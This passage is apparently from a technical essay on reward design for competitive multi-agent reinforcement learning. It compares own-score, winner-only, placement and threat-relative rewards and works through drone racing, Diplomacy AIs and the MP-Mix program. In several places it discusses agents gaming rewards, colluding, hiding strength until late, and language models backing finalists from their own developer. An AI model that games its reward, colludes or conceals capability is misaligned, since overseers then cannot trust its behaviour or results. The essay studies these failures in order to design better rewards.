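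Narrowing the gaps does help if the reward also includes the agent's own score. Suppose each place above last adds *b* to that score. Gathering then gives A 23 + *b* and hitting C gives it 20 + 2*b*, so hitting C gives the higher reward only if *b* is more than 3. A designer could therefore keep some reward for placement by setting *b* below the number of points an agent gives up for each place it gains by harming rivals. This doesn't work if the agent loses no points by harming rivals, because even a tiny reward for placement would then make the harm worthwhile.

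### What own-score reward gives up

Agents rewarded for their own score may not try hard enough to win. Suppose A could replace its sure gain of 3 points with a one-in-four chance of gaining 11. The gamble gains 2.75 points on average, so an own-score agent turns it down. But 11 points would put A on 31, ahead of B's 30, and A has no other way to win. Own-score reward also gives an agent no reason to overtake a rival if staying behind earns as many points. In car racing, for example, one agent followed a fast opponent instead of passing it.

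An agent's own score also includes luck that all the players share. If some maps give everyone 20 extra points, a good score may reflect the map more than the agent's decisions, and training may need many more games to tell the two apart. Ranking removes this common luck, as Green and Stokey showed, and so does subtracting the rivals' mean, but both let an agent gain from a rival's loss. It is safer to run a reference agent on the same maps in separate games and subtract its average score, because the agent in training cannot change that average by harming anyone.

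Collusion is a risk under any of these rewards, but it takes different forms. The working-paper version of *Tournaments and Piece Rates Revisited* (Güth, Levínský and colleagues, 2010) notes that agents competing for a fixed prize can agree to make little effort, since one of them will still collect the full prize. Own-score reward discourages this because every agent that slacks loses points.

However, agents rewarded for their own score may find ways to help each other score without playing well. If a game awards 5 points for capturing a flag and deducts nothing for losing one, two agents can take turns letting each other capture it. Subtracting the rivals' mean score from each agent's own would stop this in a two-player game, where each agent's gain cancels the other's. In a four-player game, each of the two would still gain 5 − 5/3, or about 3.3 points, every time they had each captured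 the flag once.

Rewarding an agent's own score works only if the game has a score worth maximising. Chess, for example, has only a result. If a designer invents a score for it, such as the value of the pieces captured, the agent may take pieces when it should be going for checkmate. The mahjong AI Suphx does not use each round's score as its reward for a similar reason.

The score should also come from a source that rivals cannot falsify, unlike the peers' scores in the tomato-packing experiment. It should not itself reward harm. In a game that awards points for knocking out opponents, an agent rewarded for its own score will knock out bystanders whenever they are the easiest source of points.

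## Rewarding only the winner

A winner-only reward gives an agent points for coming first and nothing for any other place. Second place is then worth no more than last, so an agent gains nothing by harming a rival to move from third to second. In the four-player example, where B has 30 points, C 24, A 20 and D 19, moving up to second was A's only reason for hitting C.

| A's move | Winner | Placement prize | Winner-only reward |
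|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | B | 1 | 0 |
| Take 7 from B | C | 1 | 0 |
| Take 7 from C | B | 2 | 0 |
| Take 7 from D | B | 1 | 0 |

A no longer has a reason to hit C, but it has no reason to gather either, because it can't win with its own 20 points. The harm incentive is meaningless here, since A gains nothing from a rival's loss but would also lose nothing by throwing away all its points to cause one. A designer who wants to measure the harm incentive of an agent trained this way should do so in positions where the agent can still win.

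Training gives the agent no guidance in A's position, since every move earns the same reward. Its choice there will depend on chance and on habits it picked up elsewhere. If it chose among the four moves at random, it would harm someone three times out of four. If hitting the leader had won it closer games, it would probably hit B here too.

Adding a small reward for A's own score breaks the tie. Suppose the reward is 100 for first place plus 0.01 for each point, and no score can exceed 100 points. A now earns 0.23 by gathering and 0.20 by hitting anyone, so it gathers. The points can never be worth more than 1, so A would give up at most one percentage point of its chance of winning to collect them. But if A would score the same either way, it is still indifferent between attacking a rival and leaving it alone.

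### Kingmaking

If A hits B, C wins by 24 points to 23. A cannot win but can decide who does, which board game players call kingmaking. B may have played better and still earn nothing because of a choice that made no difference to A.

Kingmaking adds noise to training, because B's reward depends partly on A's arbitrary choice. It also adds noise to evaluation, because win counts depend partly on whom the losers happened to attack. Finally, it makes collusion easy. Someone who enters two agents in a competition can have the weaker one, once it can no longer win, attack the stronger one's rivals without losing any reward.

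An indifferent player is also a danger to an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy. The relaxed player faced this danger in MacQueen and Wright's Offense-Defense game because nothing prevented the two attackers from changing their original choice.

### Weak rivals who might still win

C and D were safe from a deliberate attack in the example because only one move remained and A had no chance. Earlier in a game, almost everyone has some chance of winning. To see what a winner-only reward does then, suppose that each agent has a strength and that

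chance of winning = own strength ÷ total strength.

Suppose four agents have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each wins with probability equal to its share of the total strength. Our agent has strength 3, so its chance of winning is 3/10. If it destroys one unit of a rival's strength, the total falls to 9 and its chance rises to 3/9, or about 0.333. The gain is the same whether it weakens the strongest rival or the weakest.

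For comparison, consider placement reward, and suppose a rival finishes ahead of our agent with probability equal to the rival's strength divided by their combined strength. Our agent's average place is then one plus the sum of these probabilities over all rivals. The strongest rival finishes ahead 4/7 of the time, or 3/6 after losing a unit, so that loss improves our agent's average place by 0.07. The weakest rival finishes ahead 1/4 of the time, or never after losing its only unit, so that loss improves our agent's average place by 0.25.

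The last two columns below show the harm incentive, measured by how much of its own strength our agent would give up to remove one unit from the rival.

| Rival's strength | Gain in chance of winning | Gain in places | Harm incentive, winner-only | Harm incentive, placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.22 |

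Switching from placement to winner-only reward cuts the incentive to harm the weakest rival by almost two thirds and raises the incentive to harm the strongest. This is an improvement if the designer wants agents to contest the lead. But the weakest rival is still as good a target as the strongest, and a better one if it is easier to hit. If an attack instead removes a percentage of the victim's strength, the strongest rival becomes the better target. Halving the strongest rival's strength raises our agent's chance of winning to 0.375, while halving the weakest's raises it only to 0.316.

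The weakest rival in this model wins one game in ten, so it is a minor threat rather than a bystander. If a rival's chance of winning is *q*, removing it raises our agent's chance from *p* to *p* ÷ (1 − *q*). Removing a rival with a 1% chance would raise our agent's chance only from 0.300 to 0.303, and removing one with no chance would not raise it at all. Winner-only reward therefore protects bystanders only when they have no real chance of winning, so it protects no one at the start of a game between equal agents.

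### Two drones and one lead

A drone-racing experiment shows how competitive drones can become when they are rewarded for leading. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of small drones in simulation and then flew the policies on real ones. A drone earned 10 for passing a gate while leading, 5 for passing it otherwise, and 50 for completing a lap while leading. The reward also penalized abrupt turning commands and subtracted 2 for a crash that ended the drone's race and 0.1 for lesser contact.

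The drone behind still earned 5 per gate, so this was not a pure winner-only reward. Each lap had six gate passes, so a drone that led throughout earned 110 per lap before penalties and one that trailed throughout earned 30. A trailing drone could therefore gain up to 80 per lap if its opponent crashed.

The team compared four ways of training:

| Training | Opponent present | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
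| Dense, single | No | Progress towards the next gate |
| Sparse, single | No | Gates and laps, as above |
| Dense, multi | Yes | Progress, plus a bonus for gaining ground on the opponent |
| Sparse, multi | Yes | Gates and laps, as above |

The policies then raced each other over three laps, fifty times per pairing, on two tracks with and without obstacles. Those trained with the sparse reward and an opponent won 91.17% of simulated races on average. Against policies trained alone and rewarded for progress, they won all 50 races on the easier track without obstacles and 42 of 50 on the harder one.

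Obstacles made more difference. To reach the next gate, a drone first had to fly away from it, which the progress reward penalised. Flying alone, the dense single-agent policy completed none of its three-lap runs on either track with obstacles. The sparse single-agent policy completed 98% of its runs on the easier track and none on the harder one. The dense multi-agent policy also failed with obstacles, while the sparse multi-agent policy succeeded. Since the two sparse conditions used the same reward, the opponent's presence probably explains why their results differed.

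The drones also learned to obstruct each other, although no part of the reward was for doing so. In one real race, a drone with a slight lead flew a wide line into a gate and forced its opponent outwards into the frame. The leader benefits from this harm because the opponent's collision protects its larger rewards, though a racing fan might call the move good defence. When the opponent had already crashed, the surviving drone flew more cautiously. Its mean speed on the harder track fell from 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4.

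The sparse multi-agent policy was less reliable against unfamiliar opponents. In simulation on the easier track, its win rate fell to 62% against the sparse single-agent policy and 66% against the dense multi-agent one, often because the other drone hit it or flew erratically. In the real world, the dense multi-agent policy flew badly and lost to the other opponents, but all three of its races against the sparse multi-agent policy ended in draws. The sparse multi-agent drone crashed twice while clearly ahead, and once at the start as both drones rushed for the central gate. Pasumarti and colleagues suggest that more varied training and adaptation during a race might help. They leave the study of fast-adapting opponents to future work, so it is unknown how exploitable these policies are.

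The experiment had only two racers, so there were no bystanders. A two-player contest also cannot distinguish winner-only reward from placement reward, because second place is last place. The experiment does support rewarding the lead instead of prescribing how to fly, at least for a designer who cares about strength. Testing how winner-only reward affects bystanders would require a third drone and a comparison between rewarding second place and giving it nothing.

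### Gambling for first place

An own-score agent in A's position turned down a one-in-four chance of gaining 11 points. A winner-only agent accepts, because the gamble is its only way to win. It would also accept at odds of one in a hundred, or if losing meant forfeiting all its points.

Nutz and Zhang (2021) analyse this kind of gambling in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*. In their model, each player privately watches its own score move up and down at random and decides when to stop. If the score reaches zero, it stays there. The organiser ranks the players by their stopping scores and pays them by rank. No player can affect another's score.

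When the scores have no tendency to rise or fall, the highest score at which anyone stops in equilibrium is

starting score × (first prize − last prize) ÷ (average prize − last prize).

For four players who start with 20 points, the model gives these results:

| Prizes | Highest stopping score | Median score | Players below 5 points | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 40 | 20 | 12.5% | 32 |
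| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 80 | 10 | 40% | 46 |

The average over all players is 20 points in both rows, so the gambling does not lower it. The gambling spreads the scores out, so the winner does better and the typical player does worse. If scores tend to fall over time, gambling longer also lowers the average. Nutz and Zhang note that under winner-only prizes even a slight downward tendency can cause large average losses, and they show that more equal prizes greatly reduce these losses. If scores tend to rise, more equal prizes can be better or worse, depending on how much the organiser dislikes risk.

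The best way to divide the prize depends on what the designer wants from the field. In this model, winner-only prizes always maximise the top player's expected score, so they suit a contest that needs one good design and can discard the rest. They are much less suitable when every entrant needs to do reasonably well. If scores have no tendency to rise or fall, paying the top seven of ten players equally gets the best score from the player in fifth place.

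The players in this model harm only themselves, but in a shared environment a failed gamble may hurt others. A driver with nothing to lose by finishing last has reason to try an overtake that usually fails, and the failed attempt may involve a collision with nearby cars. Removing the reward for passing bystanders does not prevent this by-product harm and could make it more frequent.

### Learning from rare wins

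An agent rewarded only for winning learns little from the games it loses. In a field of 20 equal agents, each loses 19 of every 20 games on average, and it gets the same reward for a close second as for a distant last. A beginner among capable opponents may never win, and then it can't use its reward to learn which of its moves were better.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, dealt with this by paying beginners for something easier. They trained simulated bodies, some with four legs and some humanoid, in two-player contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. In sumo, the winner received +1000 and the loser −1000, and a draw gave both −1000. A body that cannot stand up is very unlikely to win by accident, so the team added an exploration reward at every step for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. They then phased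 it out:

reward = *α* × exploration reward + (1 − *α*) × competition reward.

Agents received the competition reward only at the end of each contest. The weight *α* fell steadily to zero, and in a typical run the exploration reward lasted only the first 10–15% of training.

To check whether phasing out the exploration reward mattered, they trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. The agents whose exploration reward had ended clearly beat these other agents in matches of 800 games. The sumo wrestlers, goalkeepers and kickers that kept the exploration reward had learned to collect it rather than to win. The wrestlers learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, the goalkeepers learned to stay upright but not to save penalties, and the kickers tried to carry the ball to the goal.

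With more than two players, the choice of early reward also matters because an agent that starts with placement reward may learn to attack rivals like C. After a switch to winner-only reward, it has no incentive to stop doing so in positions where it cannot win, since all its moves there earn nothing. Starting with own-score reward is safer, because the habit left over in those positions is then gathering. Keeping a very small own-score term throughout training would help preserve that habit. Results from Bansal and colleagues suggest keeping the term small, although they tested only a full-sized exploration reward.

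Like the drones, their agents became too specialised when they trained against the same opponent for a long time. Training three policies together and drawing opponents from the whole group made the humanoid wrestlers stronger against independently trained ones, but made little difference to the four-legged wrestlers.

### Diplomacy and the price of a draw

People who play the board game Diplomacy have long argued about what anyone but the winner should get. Seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and an outright win, or solo, goes to a player who controls 18 of them. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues assembled more than 150,000 human games to train an AI player. About 40% of those games ended in a solo and 60% in a draw.

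Someone who values only a solo is playing for a winner-only reward. Brandon Fogel, who compares scoring systems in an article in Diplomacy World (2020), calls this "solo-or-bust". The two most common alternatives give the winner of a solo everything but divide the points differently in a draw. Draw-size scoring gives every surviving player an equal share. Sum-of-squares scoring gives each player

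(own centres)² ÷ (sum of every player's centres squared).

Both rules split a fixed total, so they are still zero-sum, as *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) points out, but they encourage harm to different rivals. Suppose four players remain, with 14, 11, 8 and 1 centres, and our player has 8. It can take one centre before the game ends in a draw. The scores are out of 100.

| Scoring system | Before | Takes a centre from the leader | Takes the weakest player's last centre |
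|---|---|---|---|
| Solo only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw-size | 25 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Sum-of-squares | 16.8 | 21.8 | 20.4 |
| Tribute | 16.5 | 18.5 | 23 |

Draw-size scoring rewards a player for eliminating the weakest rival, who had no prospect of winning, but not for weakening the leader. Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* describes players "improving" a draw by eliminating participants who are not crucial to it. This is the same problem as A's hit on C, but here the rule that creates it doesn't rank the survivors.

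Sum-of-squares scoring does better. If a player with *c* centres takes one from a rival with *r*, the sum of squares changes by 2(*c* + 1 − *r*), so the player's share rises more when the rival is larger. But taking the weakest player's last centre still raises our player's score by 3.6 points, compared with 5.0 for taking one from the leader, so a weak neighbour who is easier to attack may well be the better target.

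Fogel designed Tribute to turn players against the leader. Every player gets one point per centre, the survivors share 66 points, and each of the others gives the leader one point for every centre the leader holds above six. In the example, a centre taken from the leader is worth 2 points to our player and an ordinary centre taken from anyone else is worth 1. A post in the webDiplomacy forum thread *Scoring systems* (2020) pointed out that eliminating one of four survivors raises each remaining survivor's share of the 66 points by 5.5, which outweighs the extra point for attacking the leader.

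Fogel also examines Carnage, which scores players by rank with a tiny bonus for centres, so it is close to a placement reward. He averages over every possible division of the centres without a solo and finds that smaller players almost always gain more under Carnage by fighting each other than by joining against the leader. He reports the same for draw-size scoring. His average treats every division as equally likely, which isn't true of real games, but the result matches what the four-player example suggests about rewarding placement.

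Rewarding draws doesn't get rid of kingmaking either. A player with 3 centres gets almost nothing under sum-of-squares scoring, because 3 squared is only 9. According to Fogel's article in Diplomacy World, players in this position often turn to "janissarying", which means using their remaining forces to serve a stronger player. Under solo-or-bust, a player has no stake in the result once a solo is out of reach, however many centres it holds. But Paquette and colleagues note that, in practice, human players commonly join forces to stop a leader.

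The well-known AI players all earned something for a draw. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet first to imitate human moves and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward was the average of two parts. The first gave +1 for each centre gained and −1 for each centre lost. The second gave 34 points for a solo win or, after a draw, split the 34 points in proportion to centres. In a drawn game this is close to an own-score reward, because gaining a centre is worth the same whichever rival loses it. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) lists DipNet's paper among those that used sum-of-squares scoring, but the training reward in DipNet's paper splits the points for a draw in proportion to centres.

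Later work settled on sum-of-squares. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) uses it except in anonymous games where a human host chose the scoring. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to score draws for Diplodocus, an agent that learns by self-play while staying close to human habits. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than anyone else who played more than two games. This is good evidence that Diplodocus is a strong competitor, but it doesn't show how much sum-of-squares contributed, because nobody trained the same agent on solos alone for comparison.

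How well an agent plays Diplomacy also depends heavily on the other players. DORA, an earlier agent that learned without human games, was superhuman in a two-player version, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played poorly in the seven-player game with agents other than itself. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that training made their agents less exploitable but still left them "fairly exploitable".

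A single score can fail to show whether an agent won alone or only survived into a draw. *DipLLM* (2025), which describes a Diplomacy player built on a language model, reports both the sum-of-squares score and how often the agent won, finished a draw with the most centres, survived with fewer, or lost them all.

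## Comparing the agent only with a chosen threat

A threat-relative reward compares the agent with one rival, or a few, instead of the whole field. In its simplest form,

reward = own score − score of the chosen threat.

In the four-player example, B has 30 points, C has 24, A has 20 and D has 19. If B is the threat, A's reward is −7 for gathering 3 points, −10 for removing 7 points from C or D, and −3 for removing 7 from B. A therefore attacks B and leaves C and D alone.

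A would now give up as much as 7 points to make B, the leader, lose 7, and nothing to harm anyone else. When the reward subtracted the rivals' mean, A would give up as much as 7/3 points to make each of its three rivals lose 7, so the total incentive to do harm was the same but was spread evenly across them.

This reward suits a designer who wants agents to compete for the lead. But in this position it encourages A to make C win, whereas a winner-only reward would leave A indifferent.

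### Who counts as the threat

The designer can compare the agent with the current leader, the nearest competitor, or everyone within a set distance. *Autonomous Overtaking in Gran Turismo Sport Using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses the third rule for a racing car. The table gives A's reward under each rule. Under the third, the reward is the sum of A's lead or deficit against each rival in range.

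| Rule | Threat | Gather 3 | Take 7 from B | Take 7 from C | Take 7 from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | B | −7 | −3 | −10 | −10 |
| Nearest rival ahead | C | −1 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
| Nearest rival in either direction | D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Everyone within 5 points | C and D | 3 | −3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the leader rule spares C and D. When A is compared with the nearest rival ahead, it hits C, as it did under placement reward. When the nearest rival in either direction is chosen, A hits the player in last place. Under the distance rule, a point that A gathers counts once against each rival in range, while a point it destroys counts only once. With two rivals in range, a hit therefore gives A more reward than gathering if the damage is more than twice the gain A gives up. Here the damage is 7 and twice the gain is 6, so A hits. A range of 10 points would also include B, and A would gather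 because three times the gain is 9.

A designer who wants an agent that wins should therefore use the leader rule. When A is ahead, the threat becomes its highest-scoring rival, so the reward is A's margin of victory. But a larger average margin can come with a smaller chance of winning. In the example, A can win only by taking a gamble with a one-in-four chance of gaining 11 points. The gamble gives an average reward of −7.25 and gathering gives −7, so the rule favors gathering even though A then has no chance of winning.

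### When to name the threat, and what to reward

Suppose A has two moves left and nobody else scores. B has 30 points and C has 24. Before each move, the program picks the leading rival and rewards A for gaining on that player. A earns a reward of 7 for hitting B, whose score drops to 23. C then leads with 24, and A earns another 7 for hitting C. A's total reward is 14, although its best rival's score has fallen only from 30 to 23.

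The program can avoid this by finding the leader again after each move and rewarding the change in A's margin over its best rival. The hit on B now earns 6 because A is then compared with C, which has 24 points. Hitting C next would earn only 1, so A gathers instead and earns 3. The reward for damaging a leader cannot exceed that leader's margin over the next rival.

Updating the threat as scores change works badly with the nearest-competitor rule, because A can change which rival it is compared with. At 20 points, A is 1 ahead of its nearest rival, D. If A gathers 3 more, its nearest rival becomes C, and A is 1 behind, so its reward falls by 2. The leader rule avoids such jumps because two rivals have equal scores when one replaces the other as leader.

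A designer can find these jumps by searching the training records for moves that raised the agent's score and left every rival's score unchanged, but lowered the reward. The usual remedy is to keep the same threat for a stretch of play and reward only changes in the gap between the agent's score and that rival's.

The designer must also decide whether the rival's losses should count. Before comparing scores, the designer could add any points A destroyed back to B's score. Hitting B would then give 20 − 30 = −10, and A would gather. The reward is then A's own score minus a number that A's attacks can't change. Subtracting that number can still remove some luck that A and B share, but it gives A no extra reason to contest the lead. A bonus for finishing above B's restored score would give A that reason, and in the example, any bonus above 1 point would make the gamble for first place better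 than gathering.

Adding points back covers only damage that the game records. For example, if A keeps B away from a patch of points, nobody knows exactly how many B would have collected there.

### Turning on a leader that gets too far ahead

Another way to limit attacks on the leader is to allow them only when its lead is large. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) applies this idea in MP-Mix, a program for games that reward only the winner. MP-Mix looks several moves ahead and estimates each player's prospects. It normally chooses its own best move and assumes the other players do the same. If it leads by at least a defensive threshold, it assumes everyone else will combine against it. If a rival leads by at least an offensive threshold, it chooses the move that leaves that rival worst off.

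Here, the lead is the gap between first and second place. B leads by 6, so A would attack B if the offensive threshold were 5 and gather if it were 10. Zuckerman and colleagues reason that when two players are close together in front, they will weaken each other while the rest catch up. Once a player using MP-Mix attacks, it ignores its own prospects, so there is no limit to what it would give up to harm the leader. Subtracting the leader's score from the agent's own is milder, because the agent's own score still counts.

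An experiment tested the parts of MP-Mix separately in Hearts, a four-player card game. Each version played 500 tournaments against three players who always chose the best move for themselves.

| Fourth player | Approximate share of wins |
|---|---|
| MP-Mix with attack and defence | 32% |
| MP-Mix with defence only | 28% |
| Best move for itself | 23% |
| Always assumes a coalition against it | 20% |
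| MP-Mix with attack only | 16% |

The attack-only version did worst because it weakened its own position to hold back the leader while the other two players advanced. Its 7-point shortfall compared with the player that only looked after itself is probably not due to chance. Adding attack to defence raised the share of wins by 4 points, but with 500 tournaments each, that gain could be due to chance.

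In the board game Risk, MP-Mix with only its defensive switch won 43% of 750 games in which two copies of it played two copies of each fixed strategy. With both switches on, it won 27% of games against five different programs, and the runner-up won 20%, but no version without the attacking switch played for comparison. In *The MP-MIX algorithm*, Zuckerman and Felner (2011) added a third game, Quoridor, and again found that switching strategies beat both fixed ones in various settings. Overall, the evidence for defending a lead is better than the evidence for attacking another player's lead.

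Zuckerman and colleagues also measured opponent impact, the share of positions in which a player's choice of move can change a rival's estimated prospects. It was about 35% in Hearts and 85% in Risk, which they suggest explains why MP-Mix helped more in Risk. In Bingo it is zero. A designer could measure opponent impact before choosing a reward. If agents can hardly affect each other, even placement reward will cause little harm.

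MP-Mix follows a hand-written rule, so it can't show what agents would learn from a threat-relative reward. Evidence from trained agents is limited. Pasumarti and colleagues rewarded some drones for gaining ground on an opponent, but their two-drone races had no bystanders. Song and colleagues tested their cars only against the game's built-in drivers. Neither study compared harm to bystanders under threat-relative and placement rewards. We therefore have to infer the likely failures from calculations and related games.

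### Everyone against the leader

If every agent has the same reward, they may all attack the same player. Suppose the program names B as the threat before A, C and D each make one move. Each of the three gives up 3 points to take 7 from B. B falls from 30 points to 9 and from first place to last, although one attack would have been enough to end B's lead.

Updating the leader after each move helps if the agents take turns. Once C has hit B, C leads with 24 points and B has 23. A then gets −1 for gathering and −3 for hitting C, so it gathers. If all three move at once, they can't see each other's attacks and may still all hit B.

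When players gang up on the strongest, that player can become the least likely to win. *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, by Amengual and Toral, analyses a three-way duel in which a randomly chosen player shoots at a rival of its choice each round, until only one player remains. In one example, the players hit their targets 100%, 80% and 50% of the time. If they all picked targets at random, they would win 43%, 35% and 22% of the time. In the only equilibrium, each player aims at its strongest opponent, and the chances of winning become 29%, 35% and 36%. In simulations with four players of random accuracy, the most accurate player tended to be eliminated first.

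Models of workplaces reach similar conclusions. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2007) finds that contestants direct sabotage at their most dangerous rival, that those who work harder are sabotaged more, and that chances of promotion even out. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* (2024) reports that offering several prizes can help the best contestants succeed because it redirects sabotage towards weaker opponents. A design that protects bystanders by directing agents against the leader does the opposite, so its results will probably be a poorer guide to who is best.

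Agents can also attack a leader too little. Stopping the leader benefits all the other players, but only the attacker gives up points to do it. With a winner-only reward, each may wait for another player to attack. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study a related problem called an alliance dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating against a third, but each is tempted to cheat the other or afraid of being cheated. They generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player and found such a dilemma in 54% of them.

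They then trained agents on a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and on each turn must give one of its chips to another player or throw it away. Whoever ends with the most chips wins, and tied winners split a reward of 1. Two players who swap chips can share the win and get 1/2 each. But agents that learned independently soon threw away all their chips and got 1/3 each. When a scripted partner returned every gift, an agent did learn to give.

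Binding contracts solved the problem for the allies. The two agents that could sign them regularly tied for first and left the third, which couldn't, with nothing. The third agent hadn't provoked them, so enforceable deals can give agents a new way to harm bystanders.

With a threat-relative reward, attackers don't need to trust each other, because each earns a reward for its own hit whatever the others do. This makes it more likely that someone will stop the leader, but also that too many agents will attack it. A designer can test for ganging up by measuring harm to the leader with one threat-relative agent in the field, then with all the agents threat-relative. If the leader loses far more than it takes to end its lead, re-identifying the leader after each move or raising the threshold for attack should help.

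Language models don't reliably oppose the strongest player. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes two 2025 case studies involving the model Kimi-K2. In one, Kimi-K2 invaded a weaker model's territory even though that model had kept to their agreements. In the other, it made concessions to a stronger model, o3, which later eliminated it.

In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games in which seven language models with anonymous names voted each other out until two remained. The eliminated players then chose the winner. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, about 45%, although its rivals could have voted it out. In a sample game, two players agreed at the start to vote against whoever made the weakest case for staying. Murphy did not analyse whether strong players generally drew more elimination votes, and the models received no explicit reward for winning.

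Murphy found that eliminated models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from their own developer than other models were. Models from one developer could therefore act as an alliance without agreeing to one, so a test field should include models from several developers.

### Hiding strength and striking early

An agent that expects others to attack the leader has a reason to avoid looking like the leader. Suppose A has several moves left and has found 12 points that only it can collect. Collecting them now would put A on 32 points, ahead of B, and make it everyone's target. If the reward depends only on final scores, A does better to wait until its last move, when nobody can respond.

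Weak players can gain from holding back too. Amengual and Toral show that when the least accurate player shoots first, it is sometimes better off missing on purpose, so that the two stronger players shoot at each other. With a threshold like MP-Mix's, an opponent trained against the agent could also learn to hide by keeping its lead just below the threshold until the end.

A late jump in scores is one sign that an agent was hiding its strength. The evidence is stronger if the jump comes earlier when the designer hides the scoreboard from the other agents. Ending matches at a random time makes waiting riskier. Choosing the threat using ratings from separate matches also helps, as long as the agents can't gain by losing those matches on purpose.

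An agent may also attack a bystander early to stop it from becoming a threat. Suppose the reward is A's final margin over its best rival, and C has a 20% chance of finishing as that rival. If a hit takes 7 points from C and does nothing else, it lowers the best rival's final score by at most 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points on average. A would therefore give up at most 1.4 of its own points to make the hit. If the hit also slows C down for the rest of the match, A might give up more.

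At the start of a match between four equal agents, each of A's three rivals has a one-in-three chance of finishing as the best of them. The limit for each rival is then 7/3 points, the same as when the reward subtracts the rivals' mean. The leader rule protects bystanders only as it becomes clear who can win, so the designer should measure the harm incentive at several stages of the match.

Choosing the threat before the match and keeping it fixed removes the reward for hitting C early. But if B then falls far behind, A will keep attacking B after B has become a bystander. Choosing the threat again halfway through would correct this, but it would again give A a reason to hit C shortly before halfway.

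## Adding terms that count rivals' welfare or penalise damage

A designer can also keep a competitive reward and add a term that makes harming rivals less worthwhile. A welfare term adds a fraction of the rivals' scores to the agent's reward, regardless of why those scores rose or fell. A damage penalty subtracts an amount for every point the agent itself destroys.

In the four-player example, B has 30 points, C has 24, A has 20 and D has 19. The table adds each term to the placement prizes of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The welfare term is half the rivals' mean score, and the damage penalty is 0.2 per point destroyed.

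| A's move | Placement prize | With welfare term | With damage charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather 3 | 1 | 13.17 | 1 |
| Take 7 from B | 1 | 12 | −0.4 |
| Take 7 from C | 2 | 13 | 0.6 |
| Take 7 from D | 1 | 12 | −0.4 |

With either term, A gathers instead of hitting C.

### How large the term must be

Hitting C moves A up one place, which is worth 1, and lowers the rivals' mean by 7/3. A weight on the mean therefore stops the hit if it is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A charge per point stops it if it is above 1/7, or about 0.14. More generally, for *N* players, the term must satisfy

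weight on rivals' mean > (*N* − 1) × prize gap ÷ damage,

charge per point > prize gap ÷ damage.

| Situation | Weight needed | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-player example | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Second prize worth 3 more than third | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| 20 players | 2.71 | 0.14 |
| A can pass C by destroying only 2 points | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Adding players raises the weight needed on the rivals' mean score, because each rival then makes up less of that mean. The designer can avoid this by weighting the rivals' total score instead.

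Close contests need the largest terms because a little damage can change the order. To deter every such hit, the designer has to set the term for the largest gap between adjacent prizes and the smallest damage that could gain a place. That is a worst case, and a smaller term can be enough when a hit is less certain to gain a place. If a 7-point hit raises A's chance of gaining a place by only 30 percentage points, a weight of 0.13 or a charge of 0.04 is enough.

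A term that protects bystanders also protects the leader, which may be unwelcome if the aim is to win. One remedy is to raise the first prize. With prizes of 5, 2, 1 and 0, a 7-point hit that wins the game gains A 3, so A will still make it if the penalty per point of damage is below 3/7. Any penalty above 1/7 per point stops 7-point hits for the lower places.

Damage penalties work particularly well with a winner-only reward, because even a tiny penalty gives an agent that can no longer win a reason to leave others alone. Suppose winning earns a reward of 1 and each point destroyed subtracts 0.001. An agent that can still win will make a 7-point hit only if the hit raises its chance of winning by more than 0.7 percentage points.

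### Gifts, luck and unrecorded damage

A welfare term rewards gifts as well as restraint. Suppose A could use its last move to give all 20 of its points to C. A would finish last and win no prize, but the rivals' mean would rise to 31, and A's reward would be half of that, 15.5. Gathering would earn A only 13.17, so A would give its points away and make C the winner. A damage charge avoids this problem because it doesn't reward helping a rival.

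However, a damage penalty covers only damage that the game records and attributes to the agent. When A knocked C out of their shared patch, C lost the 6 points it would have gathered, but its existing score did not fall. A penalty per point destroyed would miss this harm, although a fixed penalty of more than 6 points for a knockout would deter the attack. A welfare term would reflect C's low score. But A gains 6 points from the attack while its three rivals' mean score falls by only 2, so the weight on that mean would have to exceed 3 to deter an agent otherwise rewarded only for its own score.

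A welfare term also adds noise to the reward, because rivals' scores change for many reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent may need many more games to learn which of its actions mattered.

Both terms can also reduce by-product harm. Collision penalties in racing are a familiar kind of damage charge.

### Mixing in other agents' rewards

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents with the reward

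(1 − *α*) × own reward + *α* × partner's reward.

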